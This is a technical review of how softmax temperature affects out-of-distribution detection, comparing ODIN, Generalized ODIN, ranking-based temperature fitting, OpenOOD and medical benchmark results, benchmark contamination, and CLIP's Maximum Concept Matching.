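*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) fitted temperatures to ImageNet models to compare networks whose logits differ in scale, minimising the NLL on 2,000 held-out images. The highest temperature among the 27 models it kept, which included convolutional networks and vision transformers, was 1.37.

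They excluded models with a fitted temperature above 3, the lowest of which was 5.76. These models had broken output layers, with an accuracy of at most 0.2% on 1,000 classes. Confident predictions from such a model are nearly always wrong, so the fitted temperature is high, which spreads the probability widely across the classes. The high temperature reflects errors on familiar images and doesn't show how the model behaves on unfamiliar ones.

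ODIN's usual temperature of 1,000 is about 730 times the highest fitted value for a working model, 1.37. At T = 1.37, a class 2 logits behind the top class has about 80 times the weight of a class 8 logits behind, whereas at T = 1,000 the weights are practically equal. The score at a fitted temperature therefore depends mostly on the classes closest to the top one, while ODIN's depends on the average gap between the top logit and all the others. Testing a fitted temperature gives little indication of how well ODIN's would do, and vice versa.

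### Fitting the order of right and wrong predictions

Detection depends on how well the scores rank inputs, not on whether they are accurate probabilities, so a developer could choose T by the ranking it produces. In-distribution data allow this for one task, ranking correct predictions above errors. Cattelan and Silva tested this approach on 84 ImageNet classifiers in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, using 5,000 images for tuning and 45,000 for testing.

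Their measure averages the error rate among accepted inputs over all thresholds, then rescales it so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. They chose T to minimise this average without the rescaling and compared the result with the NLL fit. The table shows the classifier whose MSP was worst at detecting its own errors and an older, less accurate one whose MSP already worked well.

| Score (lower is better) | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
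|---|---|---|
| MSP, T = 1 | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, T fitted by NLL | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, T fitted by order | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |

On EfficientNet, fitting T to the order gained almost three times as much as the NLL fit. On VGG16, neither fit helped. Across all 84 classifiers, the average gain was 0.037 for the NLL fit and 0.058 for the order fit. These averages count any loss as zero because a developer can always return to the plain MSP. They therefore overstate the benefit of the NLL fit, which can make the order worse. If the search includes T = 1, the order fit cannot do worse than the MSP on the tuning images, and with enough tuning images the same holds for new in-distribution images.

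Galil and colleagues (2023) had already found the problem with EfficientNet when they compared 523 ImageNet classifiers in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*. A vision transformer reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images it was most confident about, but EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 95% on its most confident images, whatever share was kept. According to Cattelan and Silva, Galil and colleagues also found that the NLL fit improved the ranking of errors for some models and worsened it for others.

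Cattelan and Silva found that underconfident models gained most from tuning, although modern networks are more often criticized for overconfidence. They suspect that training methods with soft labels are responsible. Label smoothing, for instance, trains a network to give a little probability to every wrong class. The least likely classes then add noise to the MSP, and a low temperature reduces their weight. In the table, the order fit for EfficientNet does about as well as the top-two gap, which is the limit as the temperature approaches zero.

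Error detection can therefore work better at a low temperature, while detection of ODIN's outliers mostly worked better at a high one. The remote classes that make right and wrong predictions harder to tell apart may also help to identify a new kind of object. It is therefore risky to set the temperature of a new-class detector by how well it separates a network's right and wrong predictions on familiar classes.

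Fitting the temperature to the order of the scores is safer for altered images of known classes, though the benefits vary. Cattelan and Silva measured what share of predictions a ResNet-50 could accept while keeping its original accuracy of 80.8%. On images at the second of five levels of corruption, it could accept 52.3% with the plain MSP and 55.9% with the tuned temperature. On newly collected ImageNet photographs, it could accept 76.2% with either.

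### Stand-ins for outliers

A developer can also make synthetic outliers by adding noise to in-distribution images, altering them or blending them, and then choose the temperature as if these were real outliers. Few results are available on how well temperatures chosen this way work on real outliers, and those results are mixed.

Noise appears to be a poor guide for choosing the temperature. For ODIN's CIFAR-100 DenseNet, tuning on noise selected the opposite end of the temperature range from tuning on photographs. Blending images has worked better for choosing the number of classes in LogitGap, where it gave nearly the same value on ImageNet as tuning on real outliers.

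*Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps* (Qian, Liang and Adams, 2025) describes a third case, in which Esaki and colleagues in 2024 trained a recalibration method on synthetic samples from a blending procedure called Multi-Mixup. The method beat temperature scaling on both calibration and detection, but it also uses values from inside the network, so the result doesn't show whether the synthetic samples would select a good single temperature.

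Blends can also be too easy to detect to help choose a temperature. Suppose a classifier with the classes dog, cat, bird, car and truck gives a dog photograph the logits (8, 6, 0, 0, 0) and a truck photograph (0, 0, 0, 6, 8). Because the last layer is linear, an equal blend of their features has the logits (4, 3, 0, 3, 4). The gaps between the blend's largest logit and the others are 0, 1, 1 and 4, each smaller than the matching gap in the originals, which are 2, 8, 8 and 8. The blend therefore scores lower than the originals at every temperature, so tuning on it would give no reason to prefer one temperature over another. Yet a real unfamiliar object with the logits (3.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) scores below the dog only when T is above about 1.09.

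### Generalized ODIN: a learned divisor

All the temperatures so far are the same for every input. A temperature that varies by input can change the order of the inputs much more freely. It can do this even in a two-class problem, where a single temperature never does.

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, train a classifier to compute its own divisor. They start from the observation that a classifier's probabilities are conditional on the closed-world assumption. Let "in" stand for the statement that the input is in-distribution. By the rule for conditional probability,

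p(class | in, x) = p(class and in | x) / p(in | x)

An unfamiliar input might have a 0.1 probability of being in-distribution and a 0.09 joint probability of being in-distribution and belonging to its most likely class. The classifier outputs the quotient, 0.9, which is high even though both probabilities are low. Either probability would be a better detection score than the quotient.

Without outliers in the training data, there is no direct way to learn the two parts. Hsu and colleagues instead build the division into the network and hope that training will separate them. The logit of class i becomes

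f_i(x) = h_i(x) / g(x)

and training applies the usual softmax and loss to f_i. The divisor is computed from the network's last features by a linear layer, an optional normalisation step and a sigmoid function, which keeps it between 0 and 1. There are three versions of the numerator h_i:

- the inner product of the features and the class's weight vector, as in an ordinary classifier
- minus the squared distance between the features and the class's vector
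- the cosine of the angle between them.

Since g is positive, f_i and h_i always give the same predicted class. At test time, the detection score is usually the largest h_i, though g itself can be used instead. The learned temperature affects how the network trains but is not part of the usual score.

In the cosine version, the top probability depends strongly on the divisor. With ten evenly spaced class vectors, an input that points exactly along one of them has a cosine of 1 with that vector and −1/9 with the others. Its top probability is only 25% without a divisor, but 99.99% after dividing the cosines by g = 0.1.

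Hsu and colleagues argue that training can lower the loss either by raising h for the correct class or by lowering g. Where training examples are plentiful, h easily becomes large, so there is less pressure to lower g. For less typical examples, h stays small, so training lowers g instead. Both h and g should therefore be lower for unfamiliar inputs.

The paper acknowledges that this is a tendency. The loss alone does not enforce it, because multiplying h and g by the same factor for any one input leaves the logits, and so the loss, unchanged. The limits that the design places on h and g must therefore determine the split between them. This may be why the cosine version, whose numerator can't grow beyond 1, was the most robust of the three. The inner-product version failed on CIFAR-100 until the researchers added strong regularisation.

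### Choosing the step size without outliers

Generalized ODIN keeps ODIN's small change to the image but chooses its size, ε, using only in-distribution images. The method alters held-out images with each of six values from 0.0025 to 0.08 and keeps the value that gives the highest average score. This requires no labels. The paper suggests halving the step if the coarse grid overshoots.

The reasoning is that ODIN's step raises the scores of in-distribution inputs more than those of out-of-distribution inputs, so a step that raises in-distribution scores a lot should also widen the gap between the two groups. This test is indirect, because a step that raised both groups' scores equally would look just as good on in-distribution data. The in-distribution score usually peaks at some step size, because too large a step stops raising it.

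Choosing the temperature T that gives the highest average maximum softmax probability (MSP) on in-distribution data doesn't work, because lowering T raises every MSP and the choice would always move towards zero. When Hsu and colleagues ran ODIN for comparison, they fixed T at 1,000 and used in-distribution images to choose only the size of the input perturbation.

### Where the learned divisor helps

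The table compares AUROC for the MSP, this version of ODIN, and the cosine version of Generalized ODIN with its altered images. The CIFAR networks are DenseNets. DomainNet contains photographs, sketches and other pictures of 345 classes. Its in-distribution data are photographs of 173 of those classes, classified by a ResNet-34.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | MSP | ODIN, no outliers | Generalized ODIN |
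|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 92.1% | 88.2% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 88.1% | 89.6% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 79.0% | 90.5% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 78.1% | 85.6% | 95.9% |
| DomainNet photographs | New classes, photographs | 75.1% | 69.9% | 69.8% |
| DomainNet photographs | Same classes, sketches | 75.5% | 80.7% | 84.5% |
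| DomainNet photographs | New classes, sketches | 81.8% | 85.7% | 89.1% |
| DomainNet photographs | Same classes, quick drawings | 78.8% | 96.4% | 96.9% |

The method's gains on CIFAR are very large, given that it uses no outliers. On DomainNet, however, it does well only when the image style changes. When the unfamiliar images are photographs of new classes, both it and ODIN fall more than five points below the plain MSP. This new-class test isolates the problem that most OOD benchmarks are meant to represent. The result also fits the earlier finding that T = 1 suited ODIN best on held-out CIFAR-100 classes. The large CIFAR gains may partly reflect differences in how the image collections look.

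ODIN lost some of its advantage when tuned without outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, its AUROC was below the MSP's on all five sets of object and scene photographs, although it was higher on house numbers and noise. On resized TinyImageNet, its FPR95 was 48.1%, against 7.6% in published results for ODIN tuned on outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, FPR95 was lower without outliers (40.6%) than with them (57.4%). The results for tuning on outliers come from a different paper that used the same type of network, so differences in training may account for some of the gap in each case.

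Unlike an ordinary temperature, the learned divisor requires training a new classifier and can change its predictions. On CIFAR-100, the cosine version lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.9% for a DenseNet and from 78.5% to 75.8% for a ResNet-34. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points.

### Other scalings that depend on the input

The scaled cosine similarity proposed in 2019 closely resembles the cosine version of Hsu and colleagues' Generalized ODIN, but its learned factor multiplies the cosines instead of dividing them. Other methods leave the trained network unchanged and use only its logits.

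Cattelan and Silva subtract the mean from each input's logits, then divide the centred logits by their p-norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of their absolute values raised to the power p. Applying softmax to the result is equivalent to using a temperature that depends on the input. Their best score is the largest normalised logit, without softmax. It lowered EfficientNet's ranking measure from 0.440 to 0.169, better than any single temperature, and came close to its best results with fewer than 500 labelled images. On VGG16 it was slightly worse than the MSP.

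This score is untested here on new classes, and it may miss some of them because normalisation removes the overall scale of the logits. For example, the logits (8, 6, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 3, 0, 0, 0) receive the same score, although an input with weaker features might produce the second set. Weak features are one of the two signs of unfamiliarity that Pearce and colleagues describe. Generalized ODIN's cosine score also ignores the length of the feature vector, but its network is trained with the cosine and can learn to express unfamiliarity through the angle.

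Qian and colleagues take a different approach, in which the amount of scaling depends on the size of each logit. They pass every logit through the function

m(z) = −(c/a) ln(1 + exp(−a(z − b)))

whose slope falls from c for very low logits to 0 for very high ones. Temperature scaling has the same slope, 1/T, everywhere. In their preferred version, c equals 1/T for the T that minimises the NLL, and a second NLL fit chooses a and b. No gap between two logits is then larger than it would be under temperature scaling, so the probabilities are at least as evenly spread. The researchers call this property homogenization.

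They fitted the function on 8,000 CIFAR-100 test images and tested it on the other 2,000, with house numbers and classroom photographs as outliers and entropy as the score. On all five networks, their method was better calibrated than temperature scaling but had almost the same AUROC. A version with an unrestricted c was about equally well calibrated but worse at detection. On two of the networks, this version lowered the entropy of more than half the house numbers.

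On every network, the preferred version raised the average entropy of the house numbers more than temperature scaling did, yet AUROC did not improve. Greater uncertainty on outliers helps only if familiar inputs don't also become more uncertain. The shape of the function may hurt detection. With a = c = 1 and b = 0, it lowers the top probability for the logits (4, 2, 1) from 84.4% to 37.9% but leaves it at 84.4% for (−6, −8, −9). Unlike a temperature, the function responds to the overall level of the logits, but it reduces confidence most when they are high, as they tend to be for familiar inputs.

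## What benchmarks show about the gain from temperature

The papers discussed so far mostly used their own networks, test images and tuning outliers, so their results are hard to compare. OpenOOD v1.5 allows a fairer comparison because it tested the plain MSP, the MSP with a temperature fitted to in-distribution data, and ODIN on the same networks and images. The fitted temperature raised AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 points on average. ODIN raised it in three and lowered it in five.

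### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

The benchmark has four sets of familiar data, each with its own near-OOD and far-OOD images.

| Familiar data | Network | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |
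| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-1K is the usual version of ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset that takes less compute. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of a larger ImageNet collection, while NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images. A group's result is the unweighted average over its datasets, so SSB-hard and NINCO count equally despite their different sizes.

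Zhang and colleagues trained three networks for each of the first three datasets and averaged the results, but used a single pretrained network for ImageNet-1K. They tuned each detector once per familiar dataset, on the separate validation outliers described earlier. ODIN therefore used one temperature and one step size for all six CIFAR-10 test sets, whereas in 2017 its settings were chosen separately for each one.

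### Small gains from fitting, mixed results from ODIN

| Familiar data | OOD group | MSP | MSP, fitted temperature | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03% | 88.09% | 82.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73% | 90.97% | 87.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27% | 80.90% | 79.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76% | 78.74% | 79.28% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34% | 83.69% | 80.27% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13% | 90.82% | 91.71% |
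| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.02% | 77.14% | 74.75% |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.23% | 87.56% | 89.47% |

Fitting the temperature improved detection by about half a point on near-OOD images and one point on far-OOD images, with the largest gains on ImageNet-1K. The gain was smallest on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the temperature can reweight only nine logits besides the largest there. The number of classes can't fully explain the differences, since the gain was larger on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet-200.

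On CIFAR-10, the gains of 0.06 and 0.24 points are smaller than the standard deviation across the three networks, which was 0.3 to 0.5 points. Both scores were computed on the same three networks, so the gains could still be consistent across networks, but the averages alone are not enough to establish this.

ODIN's losses on near-OOD images probably come from its change to the image, not its temperature. The maximum logit provides a rough check because it ranks inputs much as a very high temperature does if the average logit is stable. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD images, it scored 87.52%, half a point below the MSP, which uses T = 1. Temperature is therefore unlikely to explain ODIN's lower score of 82.87%. On ImageNet-1K far-OOD images, the maximum logit scored 89.57%, almost the same as ODIN, so a high temperature alone could account for ODIN's gain there.

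Generalized ODIN, which learns its divisor during training, had more extreme results. It reached 95.51% on CIFAR-10 far-OOD images, almost five points above the MSP, but only 70.77% on ImageNet-1K near-OOD images, more than five points below the MSP. Its ImageNet-1K classifier was also less accurate, at 74.85% compared with 76.18%.

### Why ODIN's early gains did not carry over

In 2017 ODIN raised one DenseNet's AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. Since then the networks, the training, the test outliers and the tuning have all changed. Zhang and colleagues did not vary these one at a time, so their results don't show how much each change contributed.

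Part of the difference comes from the choice of test images. ODIN's original results were already weak on new classes that resembled the known ones, and half of OpenOOD's results are for images of such classes. Some of the remaining difference may come from the resized image sets that OpenOOD excludes because of their artifacts. ODIN may have benefited from those artifacts more than the MSP did, but this is a guess, and it can't explain all the rest, because ODIN also did well on cropped images.

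The evidence about tuning is better, but not conclusive. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, ODIN did worse than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) at detecting outlier photographs when Hsu and colleagues tuned it without outliers. In the 2017 transfer tests, also on CIFAR-10, ODIN kept most of its gain on the DenseNet even when it was tuned on outliers from a different dataset than the test outliers.

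The choice of network matters, but using the original network families again does not restore the gain. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2026) trained a DenseNet and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR and tested them on the same kinds of outliers as OpenOOD. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the maximum logit improved on the MSP by only 0.3 points for near-OOD images and 0.8 points for far-OOD images, averaged over the two networks. If the maximum logit is a fair substitute for a high temperature, the remaining possible causes of the smaller gain are the training recipe and the test images, but no result here separates their effects.

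Regmi's ImageNet results for eight pretrained networks show how much the best direction to change the temperature can vary. The table gives far-OOD AUROC for five of the networks.

| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.06% | 88.19% | +4.13 |
| DenseNet-201 | 84.43% | 87.44% | +3.01 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 87.92% | 84.80% | −3.12 |
| ViT-B-16 | 84.62% | 81.42% | −3.20 |
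| Swin-B | 82.02% | 73.37% | −8.65 |

The last two are vision transformers. A high temperature that helps a ResNet may therefore hurt a newer network. The cause could be the architecture or the training, since newer networks are often trained with newer recipes. Cattelan and Silva suspected that soft labels were the reason low temperatures suited error detection, which would fit the same pattern.

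### Medical images and a two-class test

Two-class problems provide a check on the mathematics, because changing the temperature cannot reorder their inputs. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compares 24 detectors on three medical tasks, one of which has two classes. The MIDOG classifier distinguishes dividing cells, similar-looking cells and background in microscope images of tumour tissue. The PhaKIR classifier has classes for six surgical instruments and "no instrument", and uses video frames from gallbladder operations. OASIS-3 is the two-class task, and its classifier separates brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease.

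| Task | Classes | OOD group | MSP | MSP, fitted temperature | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | 3 | Near | 55.90% | 56.05% | 61.37% |
| MIDOG | 3 | Far | 80.91% | 81.38% | 85.08% |
| PhaKIR | 7 | Near | 50.16% | 48.73% | 41.78% |
| PhaKIR | 7 | Far | 32.51% | 32.50% | 71.82% |
| OASIS-3 | 2 | Near | 53.50% | 53.50% | 59.53% |
| OASIS-3 | 2 | Far | 78.45% | 78.45% | 58.63% |

On OASIS-3, the plain and fitted scores necessarily gave identical results. A generalised entropy score also gave the same results, because with two classes any ordinary measure of uncertainty depends only on the larger probability.

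ODIN's results on OASIS-3 isolate the effect of its image step, because with two classes the temperature affects neither the order of the scores nor the direction in which the step changes the image. Apart from rounding, the step alone must have raised near-OOD AUROC by 6 points and lowered far-OOD AUROC by almost 20.

A fitted temperature can also make detection worse. On PhaKIR, it lowered near-OOD AUROC by 1.4 points, although this result comes from one network and 427 familiar test frames, all from a single video. The largest fall, from 34.6% to 31.5%, was on frames of robotic instruments from operations on pigs. The classifier tended to label these instruments "grasper", giving that label an average probability of 94%, compared with 79% on familiar frames. Fitting the temperature on familiar frames does not reveal that confidence is higher on the robotic instruments.

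Gutbrod and colleagues found that scores based on features did much better on these tasks than scores based on logits or probabilities. ViM, which adds a measure of how far the features lie outside the directions common in training, reached a near-OOD AUROC of 98.4% on OASIS-3, where the MSP stays at 53.5% at every temperature. Their tuning was more favorable to detectors than OpenOOD's because the validation outliers came from the same datasets as the near-OOD test images. That could help ODIN and other detectors with tunable settings, but it can't affect the comparison between the plain MSP and the MSP with a temperature fitted to familiar data.

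### Stronger scores under the same protocol

Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, evaluated more recent scores on OpenOOD v1.5. Their MSP averages match those of Zhang and colleagues exactly, so the two sets of results can go in one table. Each cell gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC, in percent.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
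|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| MSP, fitted temperature | 88.09 / 90.97 | 80.90 / 78.74 | 83.69 / 90.82 | 77.14 / 87.56 |
| LogitGap | 88.72 / 91.88 | 81.37 / 79.74 | 83.37 / 91.24 | 76.70 / 89.69 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 / 92.96 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| CADRef | 88.97 / 91.51 | 79.63 / 83.49 | 85.57 / 95.50 | 79.62 / 96.27 |
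| SCALE | 82.55 / 86.39 | 80.99 / 81.42 | 84.84 / 93.98 | 81.36 / 96.53 |

CADRef compares an input's features with the typical features of its class. SCALE enlarges the features by a factor that depends on the share of their total that comes from the strongest ones, then computes a score from the resulting logits. The nearest-neighbour results for ImageNet-1K come from Zhang and colleagues.

On ImageNet-1K, SCALE improved on the MSP by 5.3 points for near-OOD images and 11.3 points for far-OOD images, while the fitted temperature achieved about a fifth of each gain. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD images, however, the fitted temperature beat CADRef and the nearest-neighbour score and came within 0.5 points of LogitGap, the best score in the table. A temperature is thus a weak choice when the unfamiliar images plainly differ from the training data, but more elaborate scores are little better on some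 near-OOD problems.

SCALE's advantage also depends on the network. In Regmi's tests on the Swin-B transformer, SCALE's far-OOD AUROC was 66.8%, against 82.0% for the MSP. Regmi's method, AdaSCALE, scales each input by an amount that depends on how much its strongest features change when a few pixels are altered slightly. Over eight networks, its main version averaged 92.7% on far-OOD images, against 85.1% for the MSP. The main version takes almost three times as long as SCALE, and a version that picks the pixels at random takes about one and a half times as long.

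Changes in training can matter as much as a fitted temperature. Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix, which trains on blends of altered copies of each image, raised the detection performance of the plain MSP on ImageNet-1K to 77.49% for near-OOD images and 86.67% for far-OOD images. It also raised the classifier's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%.

A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms. To catch 95% of near-OOD images on CIFAR-10, the MSP must reject 48.2% of familiar images, according to Wang and Xiao. LogitGap has a slightly better AUROC but must reject 52.3%, and the maximum logit must reject 61.3%. (This is FPR95 under the convention that counts OOD images as positive.)

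### Faults in the benchmarks

One badly chosen dataset can change the apparent value of a score by more than a temperature does. Regmi's near-OOD group for ImageNet contains SSB-hard, NINCO and a third set, ImageNet-O. Zhang and colleagues leave out ImageNet-O because its makers chose images that fooled the MSP of a ResNet-50. For that network, Regmi reports a near-OOD AUROC of 60.21% for the MSP, whereas SSB-hard and NINCO alone average 76.02%. If both papers used the same pretrained network, the MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-O must be

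3 × 60.21 − 2 × 76.02 = 28.6%

which is far below chance. Including this set raises the maximum logit's advantage over the MSP from 0.4 points to 4.3, and SCALE's from 5.3 to 14.0. A reader who saw only the larger figures would think the plain MSP much worse on new classes than it usually is.

Familiar objects in the unfamiliar images cause a different error. According to Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 2023 that in some OOD sets for ImageNet, more than half the images showed objects from ImageNet's own classes. They built NINCO as a cleaner replacement. Suppose that a share c of the "OOD" images are really familiar and score like other familiar images. A detector with a true AUROC of A then appears to have

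(1 − c) A + c/2

because it can only guess on the contaminated share. If c is 20%, a true AUROC of 90% looks like 82%, and a true gain of two points looks like 1.6. Contamination of this kind therefore hides part of any improvement, including one from temperature.

Balachandran found a more serious fault in July 2026, in a test built from scanned documents. The test used memos as the unfamiliar class, but the network had trained on memos, and they were also among the examples that defined "familiar" for the detector. The detector, which measures how a network's internal representation changes when parts of the network are switched off, had an AUROC of 0.326. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC on the same class rose to 0.911. Two simpler feature-based scores also improved, from 0.555 to 0.937 and from 0.634 to 0.924.

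The experiment didn't include the MSP, but the same mistake should affect it, because a classifier trained on memos is likely to assign them high confidence. A developer who tuned the temperature on such a test would choose the value that best rejects a class the classifier was trained on.

Balachandran also proposed a check for this leak. A leak is likely if a simple classifier with access to the labels can separate the "OOD" class almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.95) while detectors fitted only to familiar data stay below 0.65. In controlled tests, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of image datasets, a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, which is a hard pair but has no leak. The document error is therefore no reason to discard the OpenOOD results on CIFAR, though the audit did not cover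 ImageNet-scale test sets.

Results on even a clean benchmark depend on which images count as in-distribution. Zhang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-1K test after adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the in-distribution set. The MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD images. These drops are several times larger than any gain from the fitted temperature, and they come entirely from adding images that the detector should accept.

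## Temperature in image-text and language models

Some models can sort pictures into classes they were never specifically trained to recognise, by comparing each picture with a written description of every class. Temperature needs more care in these models than in ordinary classifiers, because their raw outputs lie in a narrow range and two programs that both use "T = 1" may have effective temperatures that differ by a factor of 100.

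### Classifying with class names

CLIP, the best-known image-text model, uses one network to turn images into vectors and another to do the same for texts. Its developers trained the two networks together on 400 million pairs of images and texts, so that the vectors for an image and its description point in similar directions. To build a classifier, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and computes the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and each sentence's vector. These cosine similarities serve as logits, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training images for the task.

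"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) has a slightly different meaning for image-text models. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines it by the list of class names. A bicycle is OOD for a CLIP classifier with the class names "cat", "dog" and "horse", even though CLIP probably saw thousands of bicycles in training.

### Two meanings of T = 1

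CLIP's similarities are cosines, so they lie between −1 and 1, and those for different classes are often only a few hundredths apart. A softmax over such numbers gives nearly equal probabilities, so CLIP learned a scale factor during training. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) applies this factor by multiplying the similarities by 100, while *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) divides them by 0.01, which is equivalent. Confusing the two conventions makes the scaled similarities 10,000 times too small.

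Suppose that an image has a similarity of 0.26 with one of 100 class names and 0.20 with each of the others.

| Temperature applied to the cosines | Equivalent temperature for CLIP's scaled logits | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 80.3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.81% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.06% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.01% |

At T = 1, CLIP's usual logits give the first row and the cosines give the third, which is already close to the high-temperature limit. From here on, temperatures for CLIP apply to the cosines.

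The scale also matters when a system averages the probabilities of several classifiers, because temperature can then change the predicted class. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues average the class probabilities of zero-shot CLIP, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features and an ordinary image classifier. They use CLIP's learned scale. At T = 1, zero-shot CLIP would give each of 100 classes a probability of about 1%, so the other two classifiers would almost always determine the result.

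Some image-text models with a learned scale still don't behave like classifiers. *Language as a Label* (2025), a study of models that recognise everyday postures, found that a single temperature brought the confidence of CLIP-type models closer to their accuracy but worked less well for SigLIP. CLIP's training uses a softmax to compare the candidate texts with one another, whereas SigLIP's training scores each image-text pair separately.

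### Maximum Concept Matching

Ming and colleagues proposed Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which is the MSP computed from cosine similarities:

MCM(x) = max_i exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Here s_i is the similarity between the image and the text for class i. They used T = 1 in almost all their experiments.

At this temperature, the score has almost reached its high-temperature limit, which ranks inputs by mean logit gap. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) found that replacing MCM with this limit changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points on their main benchmarks.

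Ming and colleagues compared MCM with the largest similarity alone, using a mid-sized CLIP model and four sets of unfamiliar images: one of plants and animals, two of scenes, and one of textures. The table gives the average FPR95.

| Familiar classes | Largest similarity | MCM, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| Pet breeds | 0.14% | 1.70% |
| Dishes of food | 2.37% | 1.86% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 2.22% | 0.33% |
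| ImageNet, 20 classes | 13.93% | 2.60% |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 69.08% | 42.74% |

On the full ImageNet, MCM raised AUROC from 83.6% to 90.8%, and reached 91.5% with a larger CLIP model. These are strong results for a detector that needs only a list of class names. But the softmax made little difference for cars and food, and for pets the detector accepted about twelve times as many unfamiliar images with the softmax as without it.

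Ming and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features and scored its outputs with the ordinary MSP. This gave an FPR95 of 59.9% on ImageNet, much worse than MCM's 42.7%. The same classifier reached 35.9% with the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, so the MSP result does not show that training hurts detection. The two methods also differ in effective temperature as well as in classifier, because MCM works close to the high-temperature limit and the trained classifier's MSP probably does not.

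### The theoretical argument for MCM

Ming and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, MCM accepts no more OOD images than the largest similarity does when used as the score. They assumed that an unfamiliar image resembles all the losing class names about equally, meaning that its second-highest similarity s_(2) exceeds the average of the losing similarities by less than a small number δ.

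The proof is easiest to follow with gaps. Let λ be MCM's threshold and μ the threshold for the largest similarity.

1. Because exp(−g/T) is never less than 1 − g/T, any image that MCM accepts has a mean gap larger than G = T(Kλ − 1) / (λ(K − 1)).
2. By the assumption, an unfamiliar image's mean gap is less than s_(1) − s_(2) + δ, where s_(1) is its largest similarity.
3. An unfamiliar image that MCM accepts must therefore have s_(1) > G + s_(2) − δ.
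4. If G is at least μ + δ − s_(2), then s_(1) is above μ, and the other detector accepts the image too.

Ming and colleagues rearranged the last condition to give a minimum temperature. For 100 ImageNet classes, they estimated μ at 0.26, δ at 0.03, s_(2) at 0.23 and λ at 0.011, which gives a minimum of 0.65. They concluded that T = 1, which is above this minimum, is provably better than using no softmax.

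That conclusion is too strong. The minimum depends on the small difference between Kλ and 1, so it is very sensitive to rounding. A threshold rounded to 0.011 could be anything from 0.0105 to 0.0115, which puts the minimum temperature anywhere from 1.25 to 0.46. The theorem also treats s_(2) as a constant, but it differs from image to image.

A developer also cannot satisfy the condition simply by raising T. As T grows, the detector must lower λ towards 1/K to keep accepting 95% of familiar images, and this raises the minimum temperature too. In the limit, G becomes the mean gap that 95% of familiar images exceed. The condition then holds only if this gap is large enough, and raising T further makes no difference. The condition must fail for pet breeds, since MCM did worse there than the largest similarity.

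### Tests of MCM on other data

The softmax's advantage shrinks on harder images. Liang and colleagues tested LogitGap with CLIP on ImageNet, using three sets of new classes chosen for difficulty or cleanliness. The largest similarity averaged an AUROC of 77.0% and MCM averaged 77.2%, so the seven-point gain from 2022 had almost disappeared. MCM's FPR95 was slightly worse, at 78.8% against 77.5%.

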